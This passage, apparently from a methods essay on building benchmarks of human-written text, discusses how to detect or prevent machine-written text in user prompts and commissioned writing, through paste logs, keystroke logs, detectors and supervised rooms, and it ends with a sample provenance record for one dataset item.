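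Nobody seems to have published a count of how much of the wording in users' prompts is machine-written. WildChat doesn't label pasted text. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, searched the opening messages of WildChat-4.8M and a similar collection and found 20,348 that seemed to combine a pasted text with the user's own request. Two annotators checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 94 and 93 of them, respectively. But a filter had already picked out these messages, so the number doesn't show how common pasting is, let alone pasting of machine text.

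A detector could give a first estimate. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used Pangram to score 2,000 opening messages from simulated users on how human they looked. It used messages of 50 to 200 tokens so that the detector had enough text. Scoring 2,000 WildChat messages of the same length would be cheap, but it would leave out the many shorter prompts.

A new collection could record pastes as they happen. Since September 2026, one version of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has marked pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks so that the model can tell them from typed text. Panthi and colleagues note that this rule would miss a third of their 300 examples. If someone writes a message elsewhere and pastes it in whole, the rule also can't separate its parts.

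Users may paste machine text in ordinary use, for example when they ask for a friendlier version of a letter drafted by a chatbot. People building an evaluation set can keep such a message if they record that a person typed the request and that the letter's author is unknown.

### Paying people to write

Commissioning lets a builder control how people write, but paid writers may still turn to a chatbot to save time.

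People asked to write new text can be strongly tempted to paste it instead. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote captions and a log recorded whether each one contained pasted text. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write. Participants whose work ChatGPT graded pasted twice as often as those with human graders. The human graders also gave higher marks to captions with pasted text, so a builder who rejects the weakest submissions could easily end up with a larger share of pasted ones. The log didn't record where the text came from, but it identified the captions that needed a closer look.

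A fuller log records every keystroke. *An empirical study to understand how students use ChatGPT for writing essays* (2024), a plan for a study of student essays, proposed recording typed, pasted, deleted and moved text with the time of each change. *TraceMind* (2026) also measured the shortest time between copying from a chat window and pasting into a draft. Both designs included a chatbot in the experiment, so the researchers could see both the chat and the draft. Someone who secretly uses ChatGPT on a phone leaves no chat record, and no record of pasting if they retype its answer. Retyping from a screen may look unusually steady, with few pauses or revisions, but a patient cheat can fake those.

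Checking texts afterwards with a detector is weaker, particularly in bulk. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) ran Pangram on ten random batches of 40 comments from online participants. Nine batches looked human overall, but the other got an AI likelihood of 80.5%, and the researchers concluded that participants might have had help with some of its comments. Pangram also classified each comment separately. A builder would need those results, because a batch score doesn't show which comments to remove.

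The surest way to get human-written text is to have people write in a room with no phones, on computers that can't reach a chatbot. No published trial seems to have compared this with cheaper methods, so the judgments below are based on how each method works.

| Method | Chatbot use it should stop or reveal | What could still get through | Likely cost in naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to use AI | Use by people who follow instructions | Anyone who ignores it | Small |
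| Paste log or paste blocking | Copying and pasting | Retyped text | Small |
| Full keystroke log | Pasting and careless retyping | Careful retyping, ideas from a chatbot | Moderate, if writers feel watched |
| Supervised room without phones | Nearly all use during the session | Text that someone memorised beforehand | Large for personal problems, smaller for replies |

Paying writers by the hour can help because it removes most of the reward for finishing quickly, and it needn't be expensive. If 1,000 replies take ten minutes each, writing them takes about 167 hours, which costs about $3,000 at $18 an hour. If one supervisor can watch ten writers, supervision adds about 17 hours. Builders should also pay writers who admit to using a chatbot, because a penalty would teach them to hide it.

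Consent is easier to get from commissioned writers, who can agree to publication in advance, than from forum posters, who never agreed to take part in a test. Commissioned writers should give separate permission for a keystroke log, because it includes the sentences they deleted, and people often delete the most private ones. The builder can keep the raw log and publish only a summary, such as the number of pastes.

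None of these studies measured how much supervision changes what people write. A man who would tell strangers online that he read his wife's messages may not admit it with a supervisor behind him. If researchers give him a problem to write about, he will probably produce the tidy letter an outsider imagines. It would be better to recruit people with real problems and let them choose what to leave out. Builders could then run the same models on the commissioned requests and on pre-ChatGPT posts about similar problems. If the models validate the two groups at different rates, the commissioned requests are a poor substitute for the posts.

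Commissioned replies have less of this problem, because forum users also answer strangers' problems from a screen. So a builder who can afford only one kind of commissioned writing should probably choose the human baseline. Paid replies won't match a forum's top comments, which thousands of voters have picked for being funny or sharp, but they may be closer to what an ordinary person would say.

### A record for each item

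Whatever the source, builders should publish the evidence for each item instead of calling the whole set human-written. Each item's prompt, answer, verdict and votes need separate entries, and "unknown" should be an acceptable value.

The example below is an invented post about a borrowed car, with a commissioned reply as the human answer.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Item 417, version 1.0 of the set |
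| Source of the prompt | r/AmITheAsshole post, with the username stored privately |
| Date of the prompt | 14 March 2026 |
| Saved copy | 40 minutes after posting, with a published hash |
| Later changes | Poster added one sentence the next day; the set uses the first copy |
| Moderation | Still online one month later |
| Account evidence | Account from 2019 with 212 comments from before ChatGPT's release |
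| Authorship of the prompt | Machine-edited: person's draft, ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar |
| Evidence for authorship | Poster's reply to a message on 2 April 2026; original draft not available |
| Detector result | Pangram 3.3 on 20 May 2026: 0.31, lightly assisted |
| Watermark or credential | No watermark test, no credential |
| Builder's changes | Removed the name of a town by hand; no language model |
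| Human answer | 94 words, commissioned on 3 June 2026 |
| Evidence for the answer | Supervised room, full keystroke log, no pastes |
| Pay | $18 an hour, with no bonus for speed |
| Verdict | YTA, from the code in the top comment on 15 March 2026 |
| Authorship of the top comment | Unknown; too short for a reliable detector score |
| Votes | Comment score of 1,240; voters unknown |
| Selection rule | Random choice from posts of 200 to 600 words with a score of at least 50 |
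| First public appearance | Prompt on 14 March 2026, human answer on 1 September 2026 |
| Permission | Poster agreed by message; writer of the answer signed a consent form; keystroke log stays private |
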